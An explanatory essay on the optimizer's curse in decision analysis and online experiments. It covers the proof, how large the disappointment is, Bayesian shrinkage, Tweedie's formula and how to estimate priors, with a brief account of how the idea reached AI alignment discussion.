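# Correcting the optimizer's curse: Bayesian shrinkage or deliberate pessimism

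## Why the best-looking option disappoints

The optimizer's curse occurs when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate, even if none of the estimates is biased. Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), which they wrote for decision analysts, who estimate a figure such as expected profit for each course of action open to a company and recommend the one with the highest figure. The same thing happens to a website owner who tests ten versions of a page and keeps the one with the most sales, or to a drug company that carries forward the best of several small trials.

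Take n options. Each has a true value μ, meaning what it is worth by the standard that matters to the person choosing. Nobody sees μ. The chooser sees a score V, an imperfect proxy estimate equal to μ plus some error. In the passages of Smith and Winkler's paper that Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reprints, the true value is the number an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. A $50,000 consulting study yields V; working out μ might cost millions. (μ can itself be an average over luck. An oil prospect with a true value of $10 million may still turn out dry, but luck of that kind runs in both directions and cancels over many decisions.)

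An option's score V is an unbiased estimate of its true value μ if its errors average zero whatever μ is, or E[V | μ] = μ. If the chooser picks an option before seeing its score, V − μ is zero on average. This changes when the chooser picks the option with the highest score, because a high true value and a lucky measurement both raise a score, and the typical winner has some of both. The average of V − μ for the chosen option is the expected disappointment, and the optimizer's curse is the fact that this average is positive.

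### The proof

Call the option with the highest score c (for chosen) and the option with the highest true value b (for best). They may or may not be the same option. Then:

V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(c) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The left inequality holds because no true value exceeds μ(b), so replacing μ(c) with μ(b) can only subtract more. The right one holds because no score exceeds V(c). The right-hand expression averages zero over the errors, because the true values alone determine which option b is, and b's score is unbiased. The left-hand expression, the disappointment, therefore averages zero or more. Ben-Haim gives the proof in this form but calls the disappointment "regret", a word most of the literature reserves for a different quantity.

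The proof requires only that the scores be unbiased. It holds for any fixed set of true values, so no prior is needed, and the errors need not be normal, independent or equally large. Ties aside, the expected disappointment is zero only if the best option always gets the highest score, and it is positive if noise ever lifts another option above it.

### How large the disappointment is

Calculating the size of the expected disappointment requires a model of the errors. Smith and Winkler start with what they regard as, in a sense, the worst case, where all the options have the same true value and the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The winner's lead is then entirely error, and the expected disappointment is the average value of the largest of n draws, which is 0.56σ for two options, 0.85σ for three and 1.54σ for ten.

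Ben-Haim explains the shift through the distribution of the winning score. If a single score falls below v with probability F(v), then all n independent scores fall below v with probability F(v)^n. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the winning score, which is the density of an ordinary score multiplied by n·F(v)^(n−1). That factor is below one for low scores and rises to n for very high ones. With ten options it crosses one at about the 77th percentile, so a winner is more likely than an ordinary option to score in the top 23 percent and less likely to score anywhere below that.

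Other sources give the values for larger n. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates exact values for up to 200 options. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) fitted the formula (0.2069·ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, which is good for up to a hundred million options and gives 3.24 for a thousand. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, computed values by numerical integration for n as large as a billion.

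| Options (n) | Expected disappointment, in units of σ | √(2 ln n) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

The disappointment keeps growing as options are added, but slowly. Going from ten options to a thousand roughly doubles it, and going from a thousand to a million increases it by only half.

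The right-hand column is a ceiling that turns up all over statistics and machine learning. Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, gives it as σ√(2 ln n) and points out that it holds whether or not the errors are independent. The derivation is short. Write M for the largest of the n errors and pick any positive number s. By Jensen's inequality exp(s·E[M]) is at most E[exp(s·M)]. That in turn is at most the sum of E[exp(s·error)] over all n options, because the largest term of a sum of positive terms cannot exceed the sum. For normal errors each of the n terms equals exp(s²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by s leaves

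E[M] ≤ (ln n)/s + sσ²/2

and the choice s = √(2 ln n)/σ makes the right-hand side as small as it can be, namely σ√(2 ln n).

The expression σ√(2 ln n) is an upper bound on the disappointment but a poor estimate of it. DasGupta and colleagues urge people to stop using it as an estimate "unless n is fantastically large". It is about 40 percent too high with ten options and still 8 percent too high with a million, so subtracting it from the winning score to cancel the curse takes off too much even in the worst case. Its slow growth also depends on the thin tails of the normal distribution. If the errors have exponential tails, the largest error grows in proportion to ln n rather than its square root.

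### Options that differ, and errors that overlap

In practice some options are better than others, and this weakens the curse, because the best option then wins more often on merit. Smith and Winkler tried three options with true values −Δ, 0 and +Δ and scores with a standard deviation of one. The disappointment figures in their 2006 paper were wrong. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants noticed, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the mistake to their simulation model and published new numbers:

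| Spacing Δ | Disappointment as first published | Corrected disappointment | Probability of choosing the best option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The corrected figures still show that wider gaps between options reduce the disappointment, but much more slowly. A gap of one standard deviation between neighboring options removes about a third of it, rather than the three quarters originally reported. The wrong figures still circulate, and Ben-Haim's notes, from twelve years after the correction, reprint them.

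Shared errors weaken the curse too. Suppose an oil company compares several plans for developing one field, and every score relies on the same estimate of how much oil is in the ground. If that estimate is too high, all the scores are too high, so the error does not change their ranking. Because the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, the error also adds nothing to the average disappointment.

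Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two options of equal true value. Each option's score is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75 percent of the time, and the chooser takes it, so the expected disappointment is half the fixed amount. If the errors are perfectly correlated, both scores are too high half of the time and too low the other half, so the expected disappointment is zero.

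When errors are normal and every pair has the same positive correlation ρ, each error splits into a shared part and a private part, whose standard deviation is σ√(1−ρ). Only the private parts affect the ranking, so every entry in the equal-values table is multiplied by √(1−ρ). With ten options and a correlation of one half, the disappointment falls from 1.54σ to 1.09σ. Negative correlation increases the disappointment. For two options with exactly opposite errors, it rises from 0.56σ to 0.80σ, because one score is always too high by as much as the other is too low.

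### Disappointment and regret

So far everything concerns the gap between a promise and what comes of it. Whether the chooser picked the right option is a separate matter. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the two in the setting of randomized experiments, where a firm tries several treatments and rolls out the one with the best average result. They define three quantities:

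- Bias relative to the chosen option, V(c) − μ(c), is how far the winning score exceeds the winner's own true value. Its average is the expected disappointment.
- Bias relative to the best option, V(c) − μ(b), is how far the winning score exceeds the true value of the best option available.
- Regret, μ(b) − μ(c), is how much true value the chooser gave up by not taking the best option.

Subtract the second from the first and the scores cancel:

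bias relative to the chosen option − bias relative to the best option = regret

Suppose, for example, that one of two options is truly better by σ and that both scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. The better option gets the higher score, and so is chosen, 76 percent of the time. On average, the higher score exceeds the chosen option's true value by 0.44σ and the better option's true value by 0.20σ. The difference, 0.24σ, is the average regret, which equals the 24 percent chance of choosing the worse option multiplied by the loss of σ.

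Disappointment and regret can move in opposite directions. In the corrected three-option figures, disappointment is highest, at 0.85, when all the options are equal, but regret is zero because no choice is wrong. At a spacing of one, disappointment drops to 0.54, but the chooser misses the best option 27 percent of the time. Each miss gives up at least one unit of value, so the average regret is at least 0.27.

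A correction can remove the disappointment without improving the choice. If ten options have equal true values and equally noisy scores, subtracting 1.54σ from each score makes the winner's corrected score match its true value on average, but the same option still wins. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, makes the point with a decision tree, a diagram of successive choices and chance events. An analyst who picks the better-looking branch at every fork may be deciding as well as the information allows, but will overvalue the whole tree by adding up the winning estimates.

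A correction can also make the choice worse. Sample splitting, the cleanest correction, uses one half of the data to choose an option and the other half to estimate its value. This removes the disappointment entirely, because the second half played no part in the selection, but the choice now rests on half the evidence. In the example with two options, the better one is chosen only 69 percent of the time after a split, and average regret rises from 0.24σ to 0.31σ.

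Berman and colleagues found the same tension between choosing well and estimating accurately in simulations of a two-treatment experiment with 20 to 100 participants, each setting repeated 20,000 times. They recommend using the uncorrected averages to minimize regret whenever the treatments differ. For an accurate estimate of the chosen treatment when the two are equal or nearly so, they recommend cross-fitting, a version of sample splitting that swaps the two halves and averages the results. If the treatments differ a lot, the uncorrected average also gives the best estimate. The two treatments had equal numbers of participants and equally noisy outcomes, so there was no difference in reliability to correct. When options differ in reliability, marking down the less reliable scores can change the ranking, sometimes for the better.

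Even when the ranking is unchanged, an inflated winning score can lead to a bad decision if the chooser compares it with something that did not go through the same selection. Berman and colleagues describe firms that test challengers against a well-tuned existing version. Switching costs money, and an inflated score for the best challenger can persuade a firm to switch when the gain doesn't cover that cost. But bias corrections tend to make estimates more variable, so a firm that corrects the score may no longer be able to tell whether the challenger beats the existing version.

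### Noise and systematic proxy error

Sample splitting corrects for random noise, such as which visitors happened to land on a page during the test, because the noise is different in the second half of the data. It can't correct errors that recur in both halves. Suppose the website owner ranks pages by clicks but cares about customers who stay for years. A page with a lurid headline may attract clicks and drive people away. A second week of testing wouldn't reveal the problem, because the headline would attract clicks from the new visitors too.

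An option's score can be written as V = μ + systematic error + noise, where μ is the true value and the systematic error repeats whenever anyone applies the same proxy to that option. Selection favors options with a high value of either error. Suppose ten options have the same true value, and the systematic error and the noise vary independently across them, each with a standard deviation of one. The combined error then has a standard deviation of 1.41, and the expected disappointment is 2.18. Half of that comes from noise, so a fresh measurement of the winner will average about 1.09 below the original score, and the owner may well conclude that the full overestimate has been corrected. The other 1.09 comes from systematic error, which no number of further measurements with the same proxy will expose.

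Measuring every option many times before choosing averages away the noise but not the systematic error, so the disappointment falls from 2.18 to 1.54 and no further. The winner's score and all later scores then agree perfectly, but the winner is still worth 1.54 less than they indicate. Detecting this gap requires checking the winner against the true standard or a proxy with different faults. A proxy that overrates every option by the same amount is a milder problem, because it makes the forecast too high but doesn't change the ranking. Systematic error that varies between options is the subject of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it, and of what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls "Goodhart's curse".

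### Where the idea came from, and two ways to respond

The idea goes back to the oil industry. In the early 1960s Atlantic Refining won nearly everything it bid on in a sale of drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico, which left it short of money for a couple of years. Ed Capen, who worked there, told AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine, that the geologists then lowered their estimated success rates, the geophysicists shrank their targets, and the research department cut its figures by another 30 percent or so. The company ended up bidding so low that it bought nothing. In 1971 Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell published the article that introduced the term "winner's curse" for the tendency of the bidder who most overestimates an object's value to win the auction. According to *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, they claimed that oil companies had earned unexpectedly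 low returns on offshore leases. In an auction many bidders estimate the value of one object, while in the optimizer's curse one chooser estimates the values of many, but the mathematics is much the same. K. C. Brown argued in 1974 that because firms choose investment projects with high estimated values, the estimates for the projects they adopt tend to be too high. Harrison and March called the gap between outcome and estimate "postdecision surprise" in 1984, and Smith and Winkler adopted their term in 2006 when they described the general case. Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu independently reached overlapping results and published them a year later.

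Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian shrinkage, which moves each score toward a prior expectation, and moves less reliable scores further. They call this "disciplined skepticism". If the prior and the error model are right, it removes the expected disappointment completely. Ben-Haim questions where those probability distributions are supposed to come from. The alternative is deliberate pessimism, which subtracts a further penalty from uncertain options, most often by ranking them on a lower confidence bound (the estimate minus some multiple of its standard error). In the equal-values case, the disappointment rises from 1.54σ with ten options to 4.86σ with a million, which is a reason to increase the penalty with the number of options searched. Whether to do so depends on how far one can trust the prior and the error model.

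## Correcting the estimates by Bayesian shrinkage

Smith and Winkler advise analysts to treat their value estimates as noisy measurements, combine each one with what they would have expected before the analysis, and choose the option with the highest combined estimate. Suppose a manager's projects are usually worth about $10 million, and a study values a new one at $20 million. The manager should expect a value between the two, depending on how much projects vary in value and how accurate such studies are.

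### The procedure for normal errors

The simplest version makes two assumptions. The true values of the options follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, which is the prior. Each score equals the true value plus an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, which is the error model. The procedure is then:

1. State m, τ and σ.
2. Compute the shrinkage factor B = τ²/(τ² + σ²).
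3. Replace each score V by m + B(V − m).
4. Choose the option with the highest result.

Say the manager's projects have a mean value of $10 million with a standard deviation of $4 million, and the studies are typically off by $3 million. Then B = 16/(16 + 9) = 0.64. The manager keeps 64 percent of the distance between the score and the prior mean, so the $20 million project drops to $16.4 million. A project that scored $5 million would go up, to $6.8 million. (In practice people often estimate m and τ from the scores themselves. Smith and Winkler's paper and Gelman's both use hierarchical models, which treat the prior's own parameters as unknown.)

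The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Given a score V, the probability of a true value μ is proportional to the prior probability of μ times the probability of an error of size V − μ. With normal distributions, the logarithm of that product is, up to a constant,

−(μ − m)²/(2τ²) − (V − μ)²/(2σ²)

This is quadratic in μ, so the distribution of μ given V is also normal, with its mean where the expression peaks. Setting the derivative to zero gives (μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ², and solving for μ gives the posterior mean, m + B(V − m). The posterior standard deviation is σ√B, or $2.4 million for the manager's project.

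If all the options are equally good, τ and B are both zero and every score becomes m, so the winner no longer has a lead. If the scores contain no error, B is one and the scores don't change.

### Why the expected disappointment is zero

Write V for the full list of scores and r(i) for the posterior mean of option i, which is its average true value across all the cases in which that list of scores would turn up. Let c be the chosen option. The chooser has only the scores to go on, so the list determines which option c is, and for every list

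E[μ(c) | V] = r(c)

Averaging over all possible lists gives E[r(c) − μ(c)] = 0, so the expected disappointment is zero when measured from the shrunken value instead of the raw score.

The proof doesn't require c to have the highest posterior mean. Someone who chose the option with the lowest posterior mean, or always chose the third option on the list, would also get r(c) on average. The proof also doesn't assume normality, which matters only for the formula in step 3.

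Choosing the option with the highest shrunken value doesn't bring the curse back, even though shrunken values are estimates too. Each one is a posterior mean, which is unbiased given the scores, so selecting on those scores doesn't bias it. Selecting the highest raw score does introduce bias, because raw scores are unbiased only given the true values, which the chooser doesn't know. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) recommended shrinkage to readers of the online forum LessWrong. One reader objected that adjusting the estimates only produces a new batch of estimates, so either the first batch was careless or the same problem comes back. Another reader pointed to a passage in Smith and Winkler's paper that answers this objection.

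Posterior means are, however, biased in the old sense, because their average for a project with a given true value generally differs from that value. A project truly worth $18 million gets scores that average $18 million, but the manager then moves them toward $10 million, so its posterior mean averages only $15.1 million. Projects worth less than $10 million are overestimated on average, and the two biases balance across the whole population that the prior describes. The guarantee of zero disappointment applies to that population. It no longer holds if the prior differs from the distribution that produced the true values, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out.

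### How the correction keeps pace with the search

The disappointment from taking raw scores at face value grows with the number of options, n. The rule corrects for this even though it doesn't include n. It subtracts (1 − B)(V − m) from a score, so it subtracts more from a higher score, and the winner of a larger search usually has a higher score.

Take m = 0 and τ = σ = 1, so that B is one half. The scores then vary for two reasons, real differences and error, and have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 1.41 × 1.54 = 2.18. The same calculation for other values of n gives:

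| Options (n) | Average winning score | Average amount removed | Average true value of the winner | Average true value of the best option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The rule removes 1.09 on average with ten options and 2.29 with a thousand, which in each case is exactly the bias in the winning score. The chooser doesn't have to know how many options were searched. The larger search is still worth doing, since the winner's true value roughly doubles along with the overestimate.

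The rule subtracts the same amount from a given score however many options were compared. If the best of a thousand options scores only 3, the rule subtracts 1.5, just as it would if that score had beaten nine rivals. This is correct under the assumptions, because whether the other 999 options score below 3 depends on their own true values and errors, which are independent of this option's true value and error. The number of options, n, therefore helps to predict how high the winner will score, but once the score is known, n adds no information about the winner's true value. Not everyone considers this settled. In *Selective Inference*, García Rasines poses as an open question for students whether Bayesian inference needs an adjustment for selection, and the answer depends on how far one trusts the prior.

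A commercial example shows how large the correction can be. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe a search for better instructions for Ash, a mental-health chatbot. In each of eight rounds they tried one to three new versions on live users for about 48 hours, then adopted the safe version with the largest gain over the current one in the share of users who came back the next day. One round produced no improvement, and chaining the measured gains of the other seven winners gave a total of 29.4 percent. Shrinking each gain toward the average of all the versions tested reduced the total to 13.2 percent. A reduction of more than half is not surprising, since only two rounds produced a gain that cleared a 95 percent threshold on its own. The company's separate figures for next-day return rose 13.7 percent over the same period, which is encouraging, but Zhu and colleagues don't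 count this as confirmation because the app was changing in other ways and those figures had no control group.

### When shrinkage changes the choice

If every option has the same m, τ and σ, step 3 applies the same increasing linear function to every score, so it improves the forecast without changing the ranking. In the table above, the winner of a ten-option search is worth 0.45 less than the best option on average, and shrinkage doesn't reduce that shortfall. It does give a better estimate of the winner's lead. *Winners curse in Bayesian optimisation* shows that, given two options' scores, the expected difference between their errors is (1 − B) times the gap between the scores. When τ and σ are equal, half of the winner's lead over the runner-up is therefore expected to be error.

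When the scores differ in reliability, each has its own B and the order can reverse. Suppose two options share a prior with mean 0 and τ = 1:

| | Score | σ | B | Shrunken value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful estimate | 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Rough estimate | 5 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The option with the rough estimate has the higher raw score but scores clearly lower after shrinkage. To stay ahead, it would need a raw score above 12, which practically never happens because such scores have a standard deviation of only 2.24. If an estimate is rough enough, it can hardly move an option away from the prior mean, whatever its value.

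Reordering also improves the average result over many such pairs drawn from the same prior, each with one careful and one rough score. If a chooser always takes the option with the higher raw score, that score averages 1.00, but the option's true value averages 0.32. Choosing the higher shrunken value raises the average true value to 0.40, compared with 0.56 for someone who could see the true values. Average regret falls by about a third, from 0.25 to 0.17, with no new data.

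The prior can determine which option looks best. One of Muehlhauser's readers made up a game with ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One box was marked 50, and that estimate was exact. The other nine each held 45 coins, but the reader had added the difference between two twenty-sided dice to each true number, which gave estimates from 36 to 60. With a prior mean of 45, the shrinkage rule prefers the box marked 50 to the one marked 60 only if B is below one third. The difference between the dice has a standard deviation of about 8.2, so τ has to be below about 5.8 coins. This is approximate because the dice errors aren't quite normal. If the contents of boxes usually vary by more than that, the box marked 60 is the better bet, even though it held fewer coins in this game.

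The reader instead argued that 60 was the highest of nine noisy estimates, so it probably had an unusually large error in it. The reader compared the remedy to a correction for multiple comparisons, in which statisticians demand stronger evidence when they run many tests. The largest of nine such errors does average about 12 coins, and subtracting that would bring 60 down to 48. But this reasoning depends on the number of estimates and assumes that the boxes are about equally full. The shrinkage rule uses a prior for how full the boxes are and does not use the number of estimates.

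### Tweedie's formula

The straight-line rule depends on a normal prior. Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, examines a version that keeps the normal errors but allows a prior of any shape. Herbert Robbins first reported the formula in 1956:

E[μ | V = v] = v + σ² · d/dv ln f(v)

Here v is the option's score, σ is the standard deviation of its error, and f is the density of scores across all the options, so f(v) measures how common scores near v are. The last factor is the slope of the logarithm of f, the proportional rate at which scores become more common or rarer as v rises.

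The derivation is short. Write g for the prior density of true values and φ for the normal density of the errors. A score of v can come from any true value μ together with an error of v − μ, so

f(v) = ∫ g(μ) φ(v − μ) dμ

The derivative of φ(v − μ) with respect to v is φ(v − μ) times (μ − v)/σ². Differentiating f therefore puts a factor (μ − v)/σ² inside the integral, and dividing by f(v) turns the integral into the average of (μ − v)/σ² over the true values that could have produced the score:

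f′(v)/f(v) = (E[μ | V = v] − v)/σ²

The left side is the slope of ln f, and rearranging gives Tweedie's formula. If the prior is normal, f is normal with variance τ² + σ², so the slope of ln f is −(v − m)/(τ² + σ²) and the formula reduces to m + B(v − m).

The final expression no longer contains the prior g, only the density of the scores, which a chooser with enough options can estimate. Geneticists are in this situation when they measure the effects of very many genetic variants on a trait and single out the largest. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* contrasts the formula with an older method that corrects each variant's effect while ignoring the other variants.

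In the upper tail, where winners come from, high scores get rarer as v rises. The slope is negative and the correction is downward. An option that scored 5 could be a 4 that got lucky or a 6 that got unlucky, and where high values are getting scarce there are more 4s than 6s to begin with. How much to subtract depends on how fast they are getting scarce. With σ = 1, three shapes of f give very different answers:

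| Shape of f in the upper tail | Removed from a score of 5 | Removed from a score of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, mean 0 and variance 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Exponential, proportional to e^(−v) | 1 | 1 |
| Power law, proportional to v^(−4) | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If estimation errors are normal, the right correction depends on the tail of the distribution of true values. With a normal tail, the correction grows in proportion to the score. With an exponential tail, it levels off, so someone who searches ten times as many options and finds a much higher score should subtract no more than before. With a power-law tail, the correction shrinks toward zero, and the most extreme scores are the most trustworthy. Such a population contains exceptional options, while an error of ten standard deviations almost never occurs, so an exceptional score nearly always belongs to an exceptional option. Whether a bigger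 search calls for a bigger correction therefore depends partly on the tail, even when the model is not in doubt.

### Why the posterior mean is the thing to maximize

Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean makes the forecast right on average, and it also gives the highest expected true value that any rule can achieve with the same scores. Let d be the option that any given rule picks from the scores. By the argument in the proof, the average true value of d equals the average of its posterior mean, r(d). For every list of scores, r(d) is at most the highest r on the list, so no rule can do better on average than picking the highest, including rules that subtract a penalty and rules that use n. The same choice minimizes average regret, because the true value of the best option doesn't depend on which option is chosen.

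This argument is simple and, given its conditions, I think unanswerable, so any case for further pessimism has to attack the conditions.

 The most important is that the prior and the error model are correct.

This approach also assumes that the chooser cares only about the average, but a company that a single large loss would bankrupt has to consider more than the average. Smith and Winkler allow for this by letting the true value, μ, stand for expected utility, which gives a ruinous loss more weight than its dollar amount. In the passage that Ben-Haim reprints, they let the analyst choose whether μ is money or utility. If μ is utility, it already accounts for risk aversion, so uncertain options need no separate penalty.

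Another condition is that the chooser has to commit now, without measuring again. Suppose one option is known to be worth 1.2, and another has a posterior mean of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.89, like the rough estimate in the earlier example. Under that condition, the first is the right pick. But there is a 41 percent chance that the second is better, so a second measurement could be worth making if it takes little effort. One of Muehlhauser's readers recommended spending most of the checking effort on the options that look best, trying to prove them worse than they seem.

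Finally, the posterior mean has to use all the relevant information in the scores, and when options share errors, that includes the other options' scores. Suppose a website owner tests many versions of a page in one week. From long experience, versions bring in $10,000 a week on average, with τ = $4,000 and private errors of σ = $3,000. This week the scores average $14,000. With so many versions, the most likely explanation is something that raised sales on all of them, such as a holiday. The owner should subtract the extra $4,000 before shrinking, which gives an estimate of about $13,800 for a version that scored $20,000. Treating each score separately would give $16,400.

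When all these conditions hold, adding a penalty on top of shrinkage can't improve the choice on average. The penalty either leaves the choice unchanged and makes the forecast too low, or changes the choice to an option with a lower expected true value.

### How the argument reached alignment writing

In his September 2011 essay, Muehlhauser quotes the account of the curse in the standard AI textbook, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. He opens with Smith and Winkler's example of an executive who doubts a favorable analysis but can't find a fault in it. He then replaces the executive with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who is skeptical of a complex analysis according to which reducing the risk of human extinction from AI has astronomical expected value. Muehlhauser answers that some skepticism is justified and that the way to apply it is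 Bayes' rule, a solution he calls "rather straightforward".

Several readers thought this was too quick. One complained that the essay's illustration gives every option the same true value and the same error, whereas Karnofsky has to compare modest, well-supported estimates with huge, shaky ones. The formula does cover that case, as the careful and rough estimates showed, and it can shrink the huge estimates to almost nothing. Suppose the error in an estimate is typically as large as the estimate itself, and the prior has mean 0 and τ = 1. An estimate of V then shrinks to V/(1 + V²), so above 1, larger estimates have smaller corrected values. An estimate of 2 becomes 0.4, an estimate of 10 becomes 0.1 and an estimate of 1,000 becomes 0.001. A modest option that scores 1 with an error of 0.5 comes out at 0.8 and beats them all. This result depends heavily on the thin tails of the normal prior,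 and someone who thinks a few causes really are a thousand times better than the rest would not accept that prior.

Other readers discussed whether a superintelligent AI would suffer from the curse. One expected it to have less trouble than people do. Another thought the problem would probably be just as serious, because the universe will always be more complex than any model of it and a mind can't fully model itself. This second reader was doubting the error model, a theme that later posts linking to the essay also discuss, including *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* and *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, both from 2019. Another reader accepted that the curse was real but had a more practical complaint about the correction, which was that it wasn't obvious what prior to use.

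## Obtaining the prior and checking the correction

The shrinkage rule requires the mean m and standard deviation τ of the true values, and the standard deviation σ of the errors. The chooser can often get σ from the measurement. In a randomized experiment, for instance, σ depends on how much participants vary and how many took part. For m and τ, the chooser has to use a record of past decisions, someone's judgment, or the current batch of scores.

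### Past decisions and expert judgment

Meta has a long record of experiments on its products. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) set m to zero, because most product changes have small effects, and estimate τ from a curated collection of these experiments. If the errors in those experiments have variance σ², the measured effects should have variance τ² + σ² around zero. The researchers choose the τ that makes the measured effects most probable.

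The record used to fit the prior has to include the options that lost. Zhu and colleagues fitted the prior for their chatbot to all 19 versions they had tested, which gave a mean gain of 1.02 percent and a τ of 1.88 percent. That prior cut the chained gain of the seven winners from 29.4 to 13.2 percent. Applying the same method to the winners alone, using the figures in their paper, gives a mean of 3.6 percent and a τ of zero, because the winners' gains vary less than expected from their standard errors. The correction then sets every winner's gain to 3.6 percent, and the chained total is about 28 percent, barely below the uncorrected 29.4. A company that keeps files only on the projects it went ahead with has the same problem.

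Mudd and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a team tests one change many times and keeps only the runs that score above a threshold. Suppose the change has no effect, σ is 1, and the threshold is 1.64. The runs the team keeps will average 2.06. Averaging ten of them appears to give a very precise measurement, so with m = 0 and τ = 1 the shrinkage rule multiplies the average by only 0.91 and gives an estimate of 1.9 for a change that has no effect. To correct this, the team has to model the selection or recover the discarded runs. Mudd and colleagues prove that no such adjustment is necessary when each option has its own true value and its own score, provided the prior is right.

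If there is no usable record, an expert can supply m and τ by naming a range. A manager who expects nine projects in ten to be worth between $3.4 million and $16.6 million is in effect setting m at $10 million and τ at $4 million, since 90 percent of a normal distribution lies within 1.64 standard deviations of its mean. But the manager may be remembering what past studies estimated rather than what the projects turned out to be worth. If the studies had errors of $3 million, their estimates had a standard deviation of $5 million. Using $5 million as τ raises the shrinkage factor B from 0.64 to 0.74, and a project estimated at $20 million is then corrected to $17.4 million instead of $16.4 million.

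### Estimating the prior from the current batch

The scores themselves also contain information about the prior. Statisticians call its use empirical Bayes. If true values and errors vary independently, their variances add up to the variance of the scores, so subtracting the error variance leaves τ². Suppose studies with σ = $3 million value ten projects at 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 11, 11, 13, 15 and 20 million dollars. Then:

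1. The mean score is 10, which serves as m.
2. The squared distances from the mean add up to 226. Dividing by n − 1 = 9 gives a variance of 25.1.
3. Subtracting σ² = 9 leaves τ² = 16.1.
4. B = 16.1/25.1 = 0.64, so the top project drops from $20 million to $16.4 million.

Ten scores give only a rough estimate. If τ is really 4 and σ is 3, the correct B is 0.64, but the estimate varies a lot from batch to batch:

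| Options in the batch (n) | Estimated B in the middle 90 percent of batches |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.03 to 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.41 to 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.54 to 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.61 to 0.67 |

With ten options, about 5 percent of the time the scores vary less than errors alone would predict. The method then sets τ to zero and treats all the options as equal. With a thousand options, the estimate of τ is nearly exact. A larger search makes the winning raw score more misleading, but it also provides better data for correcting it.

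*Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon, 2019) uses a variant, the James–Stein estimator, which divides by n − 3 instead of n − 1. Dividing by n − 1 makes the estimated variance right on average, but the share that shrinkage removes depends on the reciprocal of the variance, and dividing by n − 3 makes that reciprocal right on average. For the ten projects, B becomes 0.72 and the top project's corrected estimate becomes $17.2 million. The $0.8 million difference between the two formulas gives some idea of how imprecise an estimate of the prior from ten scores is.

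They also widen the error bars to allow for this. The usual posterior variance, Bσ², treats m and τ as known. Their formula adds (1 − B)σ²/n for the uncertainty in m and 2(1 − B)²(V − m)²/(n − 3) for the uncertainty in τ. The second term grows with an option's distance from the mean, so it matters most for the winner. For the top project, the standard deviation rises from $2.5 million to $3.0 million. If a hundred projects had given the same B, it would rise only to $2.6 million.

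When options have different standard errors, the calculation gives more weight to the more precise scores. Shrinking the scores with the prior that Zhu and colleagues fitted in this way changed the order of some of their winners. The first winner's measured gain of 5.91 percent, with a standard error of 5.00, shrank to 1.63 percent. A later winner's measured gain of 3.09 percent had a standard error of only 2.16 and shrank to 1.91 percent.

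Their 95 percent interval for the total gain runs from 4.4 to 22.7 percent, which they acknowledge is somewhat too narrow because it treats the fitted prior as known. As a cross-check, they simulated the selection in each round, subtracted the average bias from each winner's measured gain, and got a total of 11.1 percent. That is close to 13.2 percent, but the simulation drew its true effects from the same fitted prior, so the agreement is weak evidence that the prior is right.

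### Results from online experiments

Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon tested their estimator on 17 Facebook experiments from 2017, each comparing 3 to 72 versions of a message at the top of the News Feed. They treated the measured results as the truth and simulated new experiments a fifth of the size. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error across versions by about 15 percent on average and didn't increase it in any experiment. About ten versions were enough to get most of the improvement.

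Shrinkage reduced the squared error for between 85 and 90 percent of versions, but the ones it made worse were mostly those with extreme true effects. The confidence intervals for these versions also missed the true effect more often. Even with a correct prior, shrinkage underestimates options with very high true values, but its forecasts are still right on average given the scores, so these errors need not be a problem for someone who wants the best version.

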